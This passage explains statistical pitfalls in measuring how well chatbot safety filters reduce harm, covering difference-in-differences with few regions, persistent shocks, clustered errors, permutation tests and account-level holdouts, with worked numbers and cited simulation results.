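where A_ij is 1 if zones *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Each zone's expected outcome μ_i depends on its own status and its exposure, so the total effect of a plan is

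Σ_i [μ_i(D_i, e_i) − μ_i(0, 0)]

The sum includes zones without the incentive, which may lose drivers. A chatbot company could treat two regions as neighbours if many accounts appear in both.

Estimating these outcomes takes a lot of varied data. Kim and colleagues simulated six months of half-hour slots, with random incentives in each zone. Even so, the logs contained every combination of status and exposure needed for only 17% to 19% of possible plans, and the researchers had to extrapolate for the rest. They also limited how much service the worst-served zones could lose. When they allowed for extrapolation errors, the selected plan broke this limit in 2 of 3,571 cases, compared with 16% when they relied on the estimates alone. This safeguard can fail if drivers move between zones that aren't listed as neighbours. A filter that launches once in four regions gives each region only one level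 of exposure after the launch, which is far too little variation for this method.

A simpler precaution is to report total harm across all the company's regions and products next to the difference-in-differences estimate. In the first example, the company would report an estimate of −15 and a fall in the total from 80 to 71, and the mismatch would prompt a closer look. But the change in the total is a before-and-after comparison, so any general trend distorts it. The total also leaves out harm that moves to another company's chatbot.

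### Why more conversations may not help

Suppose spillovers are negligible, and a company has a filter in two regions and none in two others. The harm rate is about 20 per 100,000 conversations. Each region also has its own monthly shocks, such as a local jailbreak fashion, with a standard deviation of 4. The variance of one region's recorded rate in a month is

variance = (regional shocks)² + (sampling noise)²

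Only the sampling noise shrinks as the number of conversations grows. With one month before the launch and one after it, the standard error of the difference-in-differences estimate is:

| Conversations per region each month | Standard error if conversations were independent | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 million | 0.2 | 5.7 |

A hundred times as much data barely improves the estimate. An analyst who treats the conversations as independent would report a standard error of 0.2 instead of the correct 5.7, and would mistake almost any chance fluctuation for an effect of the filter.

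The company also has to estimate the size of the regional shocks from its own logs. It has four regions and uses them to estimate two group averages, which leaves only two independent pieces of information for this, so the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from the usual 1.96 to 4.30. With a standard error of 5.7, the estimate would have to be about 24 from zero to be significant, which is more than the harm rate itself.

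The period constants absorb shocks that hit all four regions equally, but not shocks that hit only some of them. A jailbreak that spreads in Spanish may raise harm in Spain and Mexico together, so these two regions provide less information than two unrelated ones would.

### Placebo laws and persistent shocks

Splitting months into days adds little evidence if shocks last for weeks, as they would in a long misuse campaign. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, showed how badly persistent shocks can mislead. They took data on the wages of about 540,000 women in the 50 US states from 1979 to 1999 and invented laws, choosing 25 states and a starting year at random. Because the laws didn't exist, a test at the 5% level should find an effect about 5% of the time.

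With individual wages, the usual regression found a significant effect in 67.5% of the trials. Averaging the wages into one figure per state and year removed the false precision that came from treating women in the same state as independent. The rate of false findings was still about 44%, because states' shocks persisted, with a correlation of 0.51 from one year to the next.

Persistent shocks produce false findings mainly when the treatment also persists. When Bertrand and colleagues let their invented laws switch on and off in random years, the rate of false findings fell to 5%. A filter that stays on after launch resembles the invented laws that stayed in force. The rate was also lower with fewer periods. With 50 states, it was 49% with 21 years of data, 8% with five years and 5% with three.

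They also tested several corrections with different numbers of states, half of them with the law. The rates of false findings were:

| Method | 50 states | 20 states | 10 states | 6 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard errors | 49% | 39% | 44% | 38% |
| Block bootstrap | 6.5% | 13% | 23% | 44% |
| Standard errors clustered by state | 6.3% | 5.8% | 8% | 11.5% |
| One average before and one after | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 6.8% |

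The block bootstrap repeatedly draws whole states at random, with all their years, and recalculates the estimate. Clustered standard errors allow a state's shocks to be related over time in any way and assume only that states are independent of each other. Both work well with 50 states, but with six states the bootstrap is almost useless.

The last method, which reduces each state's history to two averages, rarely gives false alarms even with six states, but it also misses most real effects. When Bertrand and colleagues added a true wage effect of 2%, the method detected it in 16% of trials with 50 states and in about 7% with ten. It finds an effect 5% of the time when there is none, so with ten states it can hardly distinguish a law that works from one that doesn't. A company testing a mitigation with a modest effect across ten regions could have the same problem.

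### Clustered errors with one or a few treated regions

In Bertrand and colleagues' simulations, half the states always had the law. Clustered errors do much worse when very few units have the treatment, or very few lack it. If all treated units start on the same date, the clustered standard error is essentially

√(v_A/N_A + v_B/N_B)

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of units with and without the mitigation, and v_A and v_B are the variances of the units' changes within each group. If only one region has the filter, its change equals its group's average, so v_A comes out as zero. The formula then ignores all the uncertainty about that region's shocks.

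In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated simple comparisons with 100 untreated units and no true effect. With standard errors calculated this way, a test at the 5% level found a false effect in 84% of cases with one treated unit, 35% with two and 15% with five. Alvarez et al. advise against reporting clustered errors when only one cluster is treated.

The formula fails in the same way with a single control. Australia was the only control country in the Change.org study, so the country-clustered standard errors that Corpus and colleagues report are probably too small as well.

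Adding more control regions doesn't solve the problem of having only one treated region, because standard methods depend on the number of treated regions rather than their share of the total. Fifty treated regions out of a thousand are usually enough, but one is too few, whether out of four or a hundred.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test like the one in the deepfake study avoids the clustered formula. Suppose harm changed by −14, −13 and −12 in three regions with the filter and by −2 in the one region without it. Difference-in-differences gives −13 − (−2) = −11. The analyst then pretends that each of the other regions was the control:

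control at −14: −9 − (−14) = +5

control at −13: −9.3 − (−13) = +3.7

control at −12: −9.7 − (−12) = +2.3

The real estimate is the furthest of the four from zero, so the p-value is 1/4. It would still be 1/4 if the filter had eliminated all harm in three regions with a thousand times as many conversations. The Change.org comparison has the same limit.

The smallest possible p-value depends on how many different rollouts the test can compare:

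| Rollout | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Two of four regions | 6 | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 |
| One control among four regions | 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| One of 20 regions | 20 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| Four regions, each starting in a different month | 24 | 1/24 ≈ 0.04 |
| Four of eight regions | 70 | 2/70 ≈ 0.03 |

When a rollout has equal groups, swapping them reverses only the sign of the estimate, so each magnitude occurs twice. A company with eight regions can reach significance by giving the filter to four of them, but not by giving it to one. A company with four regions can barely reach significance by starting the filter in a different month in each region.

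Permutation tests are most convincing when the company chose at random which regions got the filter. The test is then exact for the hypothesis that the filter had no effect in any region, even if only one region had it. If managers chose the regions, the analyst has to assume that all regions have similar shocks. This is doubtful when the regions differ in size, because harm rates vary more in small regions. If the region with the filter is unusually small, the test will find false effects too often.

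Bertrand and colleagues recommended a version of this test in their 2002 working paper, based on the distribution of estimates from placebo laws, and reported that it works well whatever the sample size. But with very few regions, the test avoids false findings mainly because it cannot produce a significant result.

If the log is long, the company can compare the gap after launch with gaps in earlier weeks instead of gaps in other regions. It calculates the gap between the treated region's actual and predicted rates in every week, and the p-value is the share of all weeks with a gap at least as large as the one after launch. With 39 weeks before the launch and one after it, the smallest possible p-value is 1/40. Alvarez and colleagues note that such tests work with few controls but require shocks to behave alike throughout the log and each shock's effect on later weeks to fade. A chatbot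 whose default model changes every few months may not meet the first condition.

### When accounts supply more evidence

Accounts supply much more evidence than regions when the mitigation varies between accounts in the same region. The analyst can then replace the period constant f_t with a separate constant f_jt for each region *j* in each period:

Y_ijt = a_i + f_jt + b·D_ijt + u_ijt

Here *i* is an account. The constant f_jt absorbs any shock that affects all the region's accounts equally, such as a local misuse campaign, so the estimate of b uses only differences between accounts in the same region and month. ChatGPT's age prediction and a random holdout both create such differences. If every account in a region gets a filter on the same day, f_jt also absorbs the filter's effect, and a million accounts again count as one region.

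Suppose one region has 10 million conversations a month, and the company keeps the filter off for a random 2% of accounts. At a rate of 20 harmful events per 100,000 conversations, the 200,000 conversations in the holdout contain about 40 events. If the events are independent, the standard error of the comparison is about 3.2 per 100,000 after one month and 1.6 after four. Even the one-month standard error is smaller than the 5.7 from four whole regions with 100 million conversations each.

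The true uncertainty is larger when a few people cause much of the harm, as on X. The analyst should therefore cluster the standard errors by account, but this works well only if many accounts cause harm.

Comparing accounts with their own past also requires people who return. In Corpus and colleagues' data, only 6.38% of petition writers wrote more than one petition, which left too few writers without the AI tool to make this comparison reliable.

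Accounts are also less separate than regions. A teenager in the safer version of ChatGPT can borrow a parent's account, and someone blocked by a filter can ask a friend in the holdout for help. Harm then moves into the control group, as it did from region A to region B, and the estimate again exaggerates the benefit. The company can reduce this by randomising groups of accounts that share a device, a payment method or an employer. Each group then counts as one unit, but a company with millions of users would still have many thousands of groups in every region.
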